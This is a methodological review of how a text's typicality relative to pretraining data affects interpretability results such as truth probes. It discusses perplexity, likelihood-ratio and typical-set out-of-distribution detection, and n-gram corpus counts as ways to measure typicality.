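# Distance from the pretraining distribution as a covariate in interpretability research

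## Interpretability claims and the inputs they are tested on

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how neural networks turn inputs into outputs. Much of it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and many of its results are claims about what these models represent internally. For example, Marks and Tegmark (2023) made the well-known claim in *The Geometry of Truth* that large enough language models represent the truth or falsehood of factual statements along a direction in their internal activity.

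The evidence came from models in the LLaMA-2 family and from sentences such as "The city of [city] is in [country]." Other sentences compared two numbers or gave the meaning of a Spanish word. Every sentence in each of these datasets follows one template. Marks and Tegmark chose simple statements so that the model's ignorance of the facts could not explain a failure to find truth inside it. They also tried looser collections of claims from earlier work, some of them ambiguous or malformed. But no dataset in the paper varies the spelling or word order of a statement while keeping the fact the same. The experiments are good evidence about short, regular English sentences, but they don't show whether the same direction would separate true statements from false ones when the text is garbled, as in "Teh city fo Lyon is in Frnace."

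Whether that gap matters depends on how much a model's internals change when its input differs from its pretraining text. If they change a lot, researchers should report their results with a measure of how closely the test inputs resemble that text.

### The methods and the text they need

Developers pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, mostly from the internet, by adjusting its parameters so that it better predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). The distribution of that text is the pretraining distribution. For every token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called activations. Later stages of training teach the model to follow instructions or reason at length, but pretraining is the bulk of training for most models in this literature.

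A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property, such as truth, from a model's activations. Training it takes labelled examples, often thousands, and the easiest way to produce them is with a template. Researchers usually score a probe by accuracy or by AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one (random guessing gives 0.5).

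Researchers use steering vectors to change a model's activations rather than just read them. They add the vector to the activations while the model runs and look for a change in behaviour, such as greater politeness. The vector is often computed from the difference between the activations on two sets of prompts. The inputs to examine therefore include both the prompts used to produce the vector and the prompts on which it is later used.

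A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a task. The standard test is to ablate everything else (switch it off or overwrite it) and measure faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that the circuit still reproduces. Templates are convenient here too, because two runs are much easier to compare token by token when their prompts have the same length and layout.

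A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network, trained without labels, that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, so the name can only be as general as those texts.

### Typicality as a covariate

Typicality is how well represented an input is in the pretraining distribution. "The city of Paris is in France" has high typicality, while the same sentence with three typos has low typicality, meaning it is far from the pretraining distribution. Researchers can't observe typicality directly, so they usually estimate it from perplexity (how poorly the model predicts a text), counts of words or phrases in the training corpus, or the distance between vector representations of texts.

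A covariate is a measured property of each input, other than the one under study, that is included in the analysis. Researchers can add it to a regression as an extra term. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) relates human accuracy on everyday reasoning items to the answer scores of 42 open-weight models. Adding two measures of how familiar the wording is (the frequency of three-word runs and surprisal under the older model GPT-2) changed the main coefficient only from 0.050 to 0.049. This result is worth reporting because it shows that familiar wording, at least on those measures, does not explain the relationship.

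The other common way is to stratify, which means splitting the inputs into bands of the covariate and reporting the result for each band. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) does this with copying prompts, grouped by how common their tokens are. In a side experiment that measured only behaviour, all five models copied tokens from the two rarest bands less accurately than control tokens.

Typicality can affect an interpretability result in two ways, which call for different remedies.

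An interpretability result may hold only for typical inputs. Suppose a model can complete "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", and a researcher claims that a single linear map inside the model links its representations of musicians to their instruments. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) measured how well such maps work for 25 kinds of fact. In the open model OLMo-7B, a good map formed consistently once the subjects and objects of a relation occurred together at least about a thousand times in training, and less reliably below that. Typicality is therefore an effect modifier, meaning that the size of the effect depends on it. A researcher who tests only relations that are well covered in training will publish a claim that is too broad, even if the measurements are correct. The remedy is to report the result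 at several levels of typicality.

Second, the method may be detecting typicality itself. True sentences are often probable. In Marks and Tegmark's city dataset, the truth of a statement correlates at r = .85 with the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it, and in the Spanish dataset at r = .95. A probe given only those sentences could score very well by picking out probable text, whether or not the model represents truth. Typicality would be a confounder, meaning a property that influences both the label and the measurement and so creates a misleading association between them. Reporting by bands may not be enough here. The researcher needs inputs that include improbable true sentences and probable false ones.

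Marks and Tegmark recognized that a truth probe might be tracking probability, so they built inputs that separate the two. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model rates "France" the most probable country. Negated sentences therefore reverse the relationship between truth and probability (r = -.63 for cities), and a probe that followed probability would label true ones false and false ones true. They also trained probes on text with no factual content, ending in either the most likely or the 100th most likely token, to see how a pure probability detector behaves. These are serious controls against confounding, but they do little about effect modification because they include no systematic set of misspelled or oddly ordered statements.

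### The behavioural findings that raised the question

Researchers first noticed the effect of typicality in models' answers. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-J-6B, whose training corpus is public, so they could count how often each number occurs in it. They asked the model to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50, with two worked examples in the prompt. Average accuracy was 35.9%, but it was 77.6 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of first operands than for the least frequent tenth. For addition, which the model did much better overall, the gap was 16.8 points. Even the "rare" numbers occur millions of times in the corpus, so a lack of exposure to them does not explain these gaps.

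This is a correlation, however. Frequent numbers tend to be small or round, which also makes them easier to multiply, so easier arithmetic probably accounts for some of the 77.6 points. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same skew towards round numbers and small integers, and still lists it among the structural causes of weak numeracy. Later training can change the effect of frequency. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) estimated number frequencies from Dolma, an open corpus of 3 trillion tokens, and compared them with the calibration of the models' probabilities. When the two numbers in a prompt differed more in frequency, base models were worse calibrated and instruction-tuned models were better calibrated.

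In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) kept the task fixed and varied the wording of the prompt. They produced 108 prompts for a news-classification task and ran them on OPT 175B, a large open model from Meta. Prompts with lower perplexity tended to give higher accuracy (r = -0.77). They had first tried counting how often the prompts occurred in the training data, but only 9 of the 108 appeared there word for word.

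That was the strongest result for this model, but on film reviews the correlation with accuracy was 0.14, which is weak and in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The idea has not held up well in later work. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) retested it on Llama-family models with 11 phrasings of each request and found no definitive correlation. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (2025) found that Qwen and Llama models solve low-perplexity maths problems more often. However, it compared different problems rather than different wordings of the same problem, and harder problems may simply have higher perplexity.

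In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) proposed a theory in which a language model's accuracy depends partly on how probable the correct output is. Their running example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Decoding follows the same mechanical rule whatever the message says, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and only 13% when it was an improbable one.

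The explanation runs through Bayes' rule. A model trained to predict text favours the output with the highest probability given the input, and

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

For a cipher, only one output fits the input, so the first factor should determine the answer regardless of P(output). In practice, the model's estimate of the first factor is noisy, so several candidates keep some probability and P(output) shifts the choice towards ordinary-looking text. In one test, the hidden message referred to names that "were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed".

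The same reasoning predicts trouble with rare tasks, because the model has had little practice from which to estimate the first factor. It predicts a weaker effect for improbable inputs, since networks usually cope with new examples of a familiar kind. The journal version, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, tests these predictions on five models and eleven tasks. Some of the results for GPT-4:

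| What varies | Task | Accuracy, probable or common | Accuracy, improbable or rare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output | Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Output | Swap each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Task | Translate into Pig Latin (common or rare variant) | 42% | 23% |
| Input | Encode a sentence in a 13-place shift cipher | 21% | 11% |

Input probability had little or no effect on most tasks. The clear exception was giving the birthdays of public figures, where the model cannot work out the answer and its training data must have included that person. Typicality is a property of inputs, and researchers often run a probe on a statement without asking the model to produce anything. The largest effects in this literature concern outputs and tasks, so it would be a mistake to apply them directly to probes.

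### What newer models show

GPT-J and GPT-4 are old models. The closest follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1, an early OpenAI model that produces a hidden chain of reasoning before it answers. Output probability still had a considerable effect on accuracy, which on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. The effect of task frequency on accuracy mostly disappeared. On acronyms, o1 scored 100% on the common variant and 99.9% on the rare one.

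That was partly a ceiling effect. o1 spent far more tokens on the rare acronym task than on the common one. When McCoy and colleagues made sorting harder by starting every word with the same letter, o1 again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on the reasoning models of 2026, and ceiling effects would be a bigger obstacle now. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% of the time with a high reasoning setting. That test did not vary probability, but accuracy that high leaves very little room for a frequency effect on such simple tasks. Scale probably helps with rare tasks as well. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes training runs with tasks inserted at controlled frequencies.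 At the lowest frequency, about one instance per batch, small models stopped improving while larger ones kept improving. When the task was ten to a hundred times more common, models of all sizes followed roughly the same curve.

*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) provides the most useful recent evidence on the typicality of the input itself. It rebuilds 67 types of grammar test, in which a model should give the correct sentence of a pair the higher probability, using words of controlled frequency. Very rare words, occurring roughly once in ten million words of text, made sentences much less probable for every model, but accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.6 points lower than with common words. The largest model of the newest family tested, Gemma-4 31B, lost the most accuracy, so greater size did not remove the effect.

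The losses were concentrated in tests that require knowledge of a particular word, such as whether a verb can be used in the passive. Performance on agreement between words held steady or improved slightly. This resembles the birthday result, in that untypical inputs reduce performance most when the answer depends on having learned about that specific item. If internal representations behave the same way, findings about factual knowledge should depend more on how typical the inputs are than findings about grammar, though behavioural tests alone cannot establish that.

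### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) builds on Razeghi and Gonen by examining models' activations rather than their answers. They report that truth probes separate true statements from false ones less well as typos and similar changes raise the statements' perplexity.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) means drawn from a distribution other than a stated reference distribution. In probing, the reference can be the model's pretraining text or the examples used to train the probe. The usual "OOD" experiment trains a probe on one dataset and tests it on another, so its reference is the probe's training set. Marks and Tegmark's transfer tests do this, as does the other work on probe generalization that Haller and colleagues review. To study distance from pretraining text, Haller and colleagues instead altered the statements, then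 trained a new probe on some of them and tested it on others altered in the same way. If the new probe does badly, the reason is not a mismatch between its training and test examples.

An input's distance from a probe's training data can differ greatly from its distance from the model's pretraining data, as negation shows. Earlier truth probes failed on statements containing "not", but when Haller and colleagues trained a non-linear probe on negated statements, its AUC did not suffer, and negation did not raise perplexity. The earlier failures therefore don't show that models represent the truth of negated statements poorly. Negated sentences were far from the earlier probes' training examples but were ordinary English. Conversely, a probe trained and tested on sentences full of typos is tested close to its own training set but far from most of the model's pretraining data. A probe that transfers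 from sentences about cities to Spanish vocabulary has passed an OOD test in the usual sense, even if the test contained no misspelled words.

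## Perplexity as a measure of typicality

Developers rarely release their pretraining data, so researchers usually can't check how well it covers a given statement. Haller and colleagues therefore used perplexity, which requires only the probabilities a model assigns to tokens. For a text of N tokens u₁, …, u_N,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁) ).

A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, and perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal. A model that split its probability evenly among 20 tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 20.

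Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short statement probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.5. Their product is 1/128, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 128, or about 3.4. Now suppose a typo lowers the third probability to 0.001 and leaves the others unchanged. The product falls to 1/16,000 and the perplexity more than triples, to about 11.2. In a 40-token text that also started at 3.4, the same typo would raise the perplexity to only about 3.8.

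Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token, so it is noisy for short texts. If surprisal varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 2 nats, and the tokens are roughly independent, the standard error of the average is 1 for a 4-token text and 0.2 for a 100-token text. The perplexity is then typically off by a factor of 2.7 for the short text and 1.2 for the long one. Many statements in truth-probe datasets have only about ten tokens, so the difference in perplexity between two of them means little, although an average over hundreds can still be precise.

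### The assumption behind the proxy

Haller and colleagues assume that a language model is a reasonable model of its training data, and so assigns low likelihood to text that is poorly represented there. There is good reason to expect this, because pretraining minimizes average surprisal on the pretraining text, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. Haller and colleagues also checked the assumption on the open OLMo models, whose perplexities correlated strongly with n-gram counts in the training corpus.

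Even a perfect model of the training data would give high perplexity to some ordinary text. "My sister's name is" is a common phrase, but thousands of ordinary names can follow it, so each one gets a low probability. Phone numbers, prices and dates raise perplexity for the same reason. A standard software licence, on the other hand, is easy to predict almost word for word after its first line, even if licences make up a tiny part of the corpus.

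Repetition causes the opposite error. If a prompt contains the same nonsense sentence five times, a capable model will predict the fifth copy almost perfectly by copying from the context. The low perplexity then comes from the prompt, not from pretraining. This is a problem for researchers who put several statements from one template into a single prompt, since the later statements will look more typical than they would alone.

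Perplexity also counts the rarity of a genre or language only once per text. Suppose French makes up 1% of a corpus. The first words of a French sentence are improbable, but after them the model assigns a high probability to more French. The rarity of French therefore adds log 100, or about 4.6, to the text's total negative log-likelihood, which raises perplexity by only 26% if the text is 20 tokens long. This may be part of why Haller and colleagues' French and Spanish translations had perplexities no higher than the English originals.

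Given these problems, perplexity is most reliable for comparing versions of the same statement, such as a correctly spelled one and a misspelled one, because content and length stay nearly the same. It is much less reliable for ranking topics or genres by how well pretraining covered them.

### High likelihood for unfamiliar data

A larger literature uses likelihood to detect out-of-distribution inputs, with the scoring model's own training data as the reference distribution. Its best-known result is a case where the method failed. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports that Glow, an image model trained on the small photographs of animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, gave higher likelihood to the photographs of house numbers in SVHN, which were unlike any it had seen, than to held-out CIFAR-10 images. The house numbers scored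 2.39 bits per dimension, the image counterpart of average surprisal, while the held-out CIFAR-10 images scored 3.46.

The same thing happened with PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel much as a language model predicts text token by token. But a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 than to house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues explained the gap partly by the variance of the pixel values. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the problem more loosely, as arising particularly when the new data are "simpler" than the training data.

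Even a well-fitted model can produce this failure. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reproduces it with an ordinary multivariate Gaussian. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue that even a perfect model would need extra assumptions to detect anomalies, because the density at a point depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. That argument doesn't carry over directly to text, since token sequences have probabilities rather than densities, but perplexity does depend on how a tokenizer divides the text. If two models both give a sentence a probability of 1/128, but one splits it into four tokens and the other into seven, their perplexities are 3.4 and 2.

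Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on one dataset and measured how well its perplexity separated that dataset from others. Perplexity detected changes of style or source very well. When the model was fine-tuned on short film-review sentences, perplexity distinguished long film reviews from them with an AUC of 0.979. It detected new subjects from the same source much less well, with an AUC of 0.602 for unseen categories of HuffPost news.

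They also used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, and tried to detect modified or artificial pairs:

| Test set | How it differs from MNLI | AUC of perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HANS | Pairs built from templates | 0.983 |
| Spelling errors | One misspelled word in the first sentence | 0.439 |
| Numerical reasoning | Number problems with heavily overlapping sentences | 0.275 |
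| Length mismatch | "And true is true" added five times | 0.196 |
| Antonym | Second sentence nearly repeats the first, with an opposite word | 0.045 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that the unfamiliar text usually had lower perplexity than the familiar text. The three lowest AUCs all involve repetition. Larger models are at least as good at copying from context, so this problem probably affects them too.

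The spelling result seems to conflict with the worked example above, where one typo tripled the perplexity, probably because the two make different comparisons. The example compared a sentence with its own misspelled version, while Arora and colleagues compared whole collections. Ordinary sentences probably differ from one another in perplexity by more than a single typo changes any of them. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, so a modern model might do better.

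The HANS result is more surprising for interpretability researchers, many of whom use templates because they seem like plain English. GPT-2 separated grammatical, correctly spelled template sentences from natural ones almost perfectly. The comparison was with MNLI, not GPT-2's pretraining text, so this doesn't prove that templates are atypical of pretraining, but it is a good reason to measure how typical they are before assuming that they are.

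### Likelihood ratios and typical sets

Researchers have proposed two main corrections. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, blamed the failures on background statistics, such as the number of black pixels in an image. In one of their experiments, this number correlated with likelihood at 0.85. They trained a background model p₀ on copies of the data with randomly altered values, which destroyed the meaningful structure but kept the general statistics. They then scored each input x by

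log p(x) − log p₀(x).

Comparing the likelihoods that two models assign to an input cancels out whatever both predict equally well. For a model trained on images of clothing, this raised the AUC for detecting handwritten digits as unfamiliar from 0.091 to 0.996. The improvement was smaller for DNA sequences from unfamiliar bacteria, from 0.626 to 0.755.

*Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (2019) applies the method to dialogue by replacing random words with others drawn according to their frequency. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses an ordinary pretrained model as the background and compares it with a fine-tuned version. In a test that used long newsgroup posts as the reference and short sentences from film reviews as the text to detect, raw likelihood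 from Llama 2 7B had an AUC of 0.008, and the ratio had one of 1.000.

Length caused most of that failure. Every extra token multiplies the total probability by a number below one, so the long, familiar posts got lower likelihoods than the short, unfamiliar sentences. Perplexity normalizes for length, which removes most of this effect, so 0.008 isn't evidence against using perplexity.

The ratio has its own weakness, which matters more here. On a collection of text-message spam, raw likelihood (0.960) beat the ratio (0.866). Zhang and colleagues note that spammers misspell words deliberately, while their method assumes that unfamiliar text is still natural language. A general language model presumably assigns the misspellings low probability too, in which case dividing by its likelihood removes part of the signal. A researcher studying the effect of typos could easily cancel out what they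 want to measure by using the ratio.

It is also unclear what the background model should be when the reference is the entire pretraining corpus. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) notes that Ren and colleagues' version has two extra settings to tune and needs both models to capture the background equally well. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an overview, concludes that the ratio doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone still has to identify and model the background statistics.

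The other correction uses the typical set, a concept from information theory that is narrower than typicality in the sense of coverage by pretraining. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but that sequence is very unlikely to occur. Nearly all the sequences the coin produces have around 70 heads. These sequences make up the typical set, and their average surprisal per toss is close to the coin's entropy, which is the expected surprisal of a toss.

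Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a test. For a batch of M inputs, they computed

| −(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) − H |,

where H is the model's entropy, estimated from its training data. The test flags a batch if this difference is too large, whether the likelihood is too low or too high. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and 100% of batches of ten, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

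But the test can't work when familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same distribution of likelihoods. A PixelCNN trained on clothing images assigned pictures of letters almost the same likelihoods as clothing, and the test caught only 1% of batches of 25 letters. The test is also weak on single inputs, and a researcher using typicality as a covariate needs to score each input separately.

Very low perplexity can also be a warning sign. Researchers can check for this by computing the perplexity of ordinary web text of about the same length as the test prompts and seeing where the prompts fall in that distribution. Prompts far below the usual range may be repetitive rather than typical.

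### Perplexity and correct answers

Low perplexity does not necessarily show that a model has handled a text correctly. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a wide class of decoder-only Transformers, the architecture of most current language models, using a task in which the model has to copy a string of zeros and ones.

Suppose the model confidently copies every prefix of some infinite string. Then for any sufficiently long prefix, there is another string, differing in a single bit, that the model copies wrongly. One changed bit in a very long input barely alters the model's predictions, so the model outputs the original bit. It gives the correct bit a very low probability, but perplexity averages over thousands of tokens, so one improbable token has little effect. As the prefix gets longer, the perplexity of the correct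 copy of the second string comes arbitrarily close to that of the first.

For example, a model that gives each of the 1,000 tokens in an answer a probability of 0.99 has a perplexity of 1.010. If one of those probabilities falls to 0.001, so that the model will almost certainly get that token wrong, the perplexity is still only 1.017.

Veličković and colleagues tested this with a small Transformer trained to copy and with Gemma 3 4B. They compared a string of zeros with one that ended in a 1. As the strings got longer, the perplexities converged while the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed. The Gemma results were noisier, partly because the model sometimes tried to end its answer early.

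They also found a problem that has nothing to do with length. Consider a yes-or-no task on which a model has accuracy a and always gives its chosen answer probability c. Its log-perplexity is

−a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c).

A model that is right 70% of the time with 70% confidence has a perplexity of 1.84. One that is right 80% of the time with 99% confidence has a higher perplexity, 2.53, because perplexity heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Choosing the model with lower perplexity would therefore select the less accurate one.

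To see how often this happens in practice, they trained a Transformer on strings of up to 16 bits to decide whether a string contains an odd number of ones. They saved the model every 100 training steps and tested each saved version. On new strings of the training lengths, log-perplexity and accuracy (measured by an F1 score) had a correlation of −0.94, so lower perplexity was a strong sign of better performance. On 128-bit strings, which were OOD, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the highest perplexities.

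These experiments show that perplexity is a bad substitute for accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. A researcher who wants to know whether a model still understands garbled statements should ask it questions about them rather than infer this from their perplexity. The experiments don't show that perplexity is a bad measure of how familiar an input is, because they compare models by the perplexity of their answers, whereas a typicality covariate compares different inputs given to the same model.

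### Which model and which tokens

Two careful researchers can compute very different perplexities for the same statement, so a paper needs to say how it computed them.

Scoring each input with the model under study ensures the right pretraining data and tokenizer, but the model's perplexity and activations come from the same computation. Perplexity may then be a mediator, and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect. Using a separate model partly avoids this problem and puts results for many models on a common scale, which is how *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* used GPT-2. But a separate model was trained on different text, and an old one will assign low probability to recent names and events even if they were common in the studied model's training data.

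The choice between a base model and an instruction-tuned one is at least as important. A base model has been through pretraining only, so its probabilities still estimate the frequencies of pretraining text. Post-training has other objectives. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of good responses, often without training it to predict the user's side of the conversation. They then typically use reinforcement learning to increase a reward r, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the earlier model. In the idealized solution, the new probability of a response y to a prompt x satisfies

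log P_new(y | x) = log P_old(y | x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The surprisal of a text now depends on its reward as well as on its frequency. With β = 0.1, a reward difference of 1 between two equally common responses makes one of them about 22,000 times as probable as the other. A rambling forum post may be very typical of pretraining text and still have high perplexity under an assistant model, because a good assistant would not write it.

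At least seven of the ten models that Haller and colleagues studied were instruction-tuned, and post-training can distort perplexity as a measure of typicality. Their check against n-gram counts in OLMo provides some reassurance, and short factual statements are probably less affected than forum posts. But no published work seems to have measured how large the distortion is.

*One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) follows the safer practice of measuring perplexity with base models. It studies why instruction-tuned models give much poorer answers when told to avoid commas or the word "the". To test whether good text without commas is too improbable, the study scored answers with the corresponding base models. Thorough answers that obeyed the restriction had only 1.15 times the perplexity of unrestricted ones for Llama and 1.51 times for Mistral, so improbability was not a convincing explanation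 for those two models. The instruction-tuned models' own probabilities could not have settled this, because their behaviour was what needed explaining.

A chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's turns from the assistant's, can also distort perplexity. The markers change the context, and because they are very predictable, including them in the average lowers the perplexity. For example, a ten-token statement with an average surprisal of 3 has a perplexity of about 20, but including 15 template tokens with almost no surprisal lowers it to 3.3. To estimate typicality in pretraining, the cleanest option is to give a base model the bare statement. If the experiment itself uses a template, the researcher can also report the statement's perplexity with the template in the context but not in the average.

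Even the right average can hide which tokens raise a text's perplexity. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) computed perplexity token by token for pairs of sentences such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself", and measured how much of the difference came from the changed words in four base models. On two kinds of grammar test, those words explained at most half of the difference. Some of the rest came from the full stop at the end, whose probability depends on whether the model predicts that the sentence will continue.

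An altered word affects the probabilities of later, unaltered words. This matters for probes, which often read activations at the last token. Two statements can have the same mean perplexity even if one has a typo in its first word and the other in its last. Prins and colleagues examine only perplexity, not activations, so a separate experiment is needed to test whether a typo's position changes probe accuracy. Researchers can make this easier to test by publishing the surprisal of every token along with the mean.

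Dividing by the number of tokens removes the most obvious effect of length, but short texts still tend to have higher perplexity. The early tokens of any text have little context, so they tend to be harder to predict, and they make up a larger share of a short text. It is best to compare texts of similar length or include length as another covariate. For a dataset, it is usually better to average the log-perplexities than the perplexities, because a few large values can dominate the mean. For example, perplexities of 10 and 1,000 have a mean of 505, almost all of which comes from the second. Averaging their logarithms and exponentiating the result gives 100.

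## Corpus counts, embedding distance and the agreement between measures

Perplexity gives only an indirect estimate of what was in the training data. For a few models, researchers can look at the data itself because the developers have published the pretraining corpus. The OLMo models were trained on Dolma, and GPT-J and the Pythia models on the Pile. Researchers can count how often the words of a test statement occur in such a corpus, or measure how close the statement is to the documents in it.

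### Counting in an open corpus

An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and its count is the number of times it occurs in a corpus. Storing every count in advance is impractical. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Infini-gram* that a table of all 5-grams in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would take 28 terabytes, and longer n-grams need far more.

The search engine infini-gram uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted list is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". Entries that begin with the same string are next to each other, so the engine can count them by finding the first and last. For "ana" these are the second and third entries, which gives a count of two. The number of search steps grows with the logarithm of the corpus size, so even a corpus of trillions of tokens takes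 little time to search.

Liu and colleagues indexed Dolma, the Pile and two other corpora, about 5 trillion tokens in total. The index needs 7 bytes per token, and counting an n-gram of any length takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. Liu and colleagues also put a public interface online, and Haller and colleagues got their counts from it.

In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compressed the index to 44% of the size of the text. This let them cover 46 terabytes, including three 2025 releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Searches are slower, taking up to 0.4 seconds for a short string. The index stores raw bytes rather than tokens, so the counts don't depend on a tokenizer.

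*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) combines a document search engine with a program that scans a whole corpus and counts what it finds. To save memory, the program stores a short code for each n-gram, so two n-grams sometimes get the same code and share a count. This happens more often with 10-grams than with single words.

Their results show why large counts should not be taken at face value. In C4, a corpus of filtered web pages, a run of ten question marks occurs 9 million times. More than 60% of the documents in the Pile are duplicates, partly because its creators included some sources more than once. A phrase with a count of 1,000 may come from 1,000 writers or from one page copied 1,000 times, and a model may learn different things in the two cases.

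Whole-corpus counts also ignore the order in which a model saw the text and how the text was split. Training cuts documents into fixed-length sequences, so two names in one long document may never appear together in a sequence. Merullo and colleagues therefore searched OLMo's training batches for about 10,000 terms. Searching roughly 2 trillion tokens took about a day on 900 processors. For the finished model, the results were very close to the document-level counts from *What's In My Big Data?*, with a best-fit slope of 0.94, so the extra work is worthwhile mainly for studying a model partway through training.

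### From counts to a score

A statement contains several n-grams, so researchers have to combine their counts. Haller and colleagues used 6-grams and took the logarithm of the average count. For a statement s with m 6-grams g₁, …, g_m, where c(gᵢ) is the count of gᵢ,

score(s) = log( (1/m) Σ c(gᵢ) ).

A ten-token statement has five 6-grams. If four of them never occur in the corpus and the fifth is a stock phrase that occurs 10,000 times, the average count is 2,000 and the score is 7.6. A second statement whose five 6-grams each occur 500 times has a score of 6.2. The first statement scores higher even though most of its 6-grams are absent from the corpus.

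Common phrases seem to inflate some corpus counts in real data. Haller and colleagues list scores for all 57 subjects in MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. Most are between 4 and 9, but "global facts" scores 12.7 and "moral scenarios" 11.8. If these are natural logarithms, the average 6-gram in "moral scenarios" occurs about 130,000 times, compared with about 650 for sociology. The web surely doesn't cover these moral puzzles 200 times as well as sociology. The questions in "moral scenarios" share a long standard opening, and a few common phrases in it could account for the score.

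Averaging the logarithms instead of the counts reduces the problem. With log(1 + c), the two example statements score 1.8 and 6.2, in the right order. Some positive constant must be added because log 0 is undefined, but the choice of 1 is arbitrary. With 0.01 instead, the first statement scores −1.8 and the second still scores 6.2. One can also report the share of n-grams that occur at all, which is 20% for the first statement and 100% for the second. Xu and colleagues use such a share, based on 50-character strings, to detect benchmark questions in web text. This measure is insensitive to stock phrases, but a string that occurs once counts the same as one that occurs a million times.

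All of these scores depend on where a typo falls. In a ten-token statement, the fifth token belongs to all five 6-grams and the first token to only one. A typo in the middle can reduce every count to zero, while the same typo in the first word leaves four counts unchanged. Once every count is zero, a second typo cannot lower the score, so a slightly odd sentence gets the same score as gibberish.

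Even in ordinary text, many n-grams have a corpus count of zero. Liu and colleagues measured, in documents held out from the Pile, the longest run of tokens ending at a given point that also occurred in the 360-billion-token training portion. The median length was six tokens, so up to half of the 6-grams in these documents had a count of zero. Shorter n-grams have fewer zeros but carry less information about word order. For example, "Paris is in France" and "France is in Paris" have the same single-word counts.

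### What exact matching misses

A corpus can cover a fact thoroughly without containing the exact wording of a test statement. "The city of Lyon is in France" may have low counts even though thousands of pages describe Lyon as a French city. A French translation of the statement will have low counts in a mostly English corpus, regardless of what the model has learned about Lyon.

Exact matching can miss most of the relevant text in a training corpus, as research on benchmark contamination shows. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of OLMo 3 for items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They applied the filters that developers use to remove test questions from training data, most of which look for matching strings. The best filter removed only 6.5% of these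 items for a set of competitive programming problems. For MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, all the filters together removed 0.57%. The filters are designed to catch copies rather than to give a graded count, so the figures don't translate directly into errors in a typicality score.

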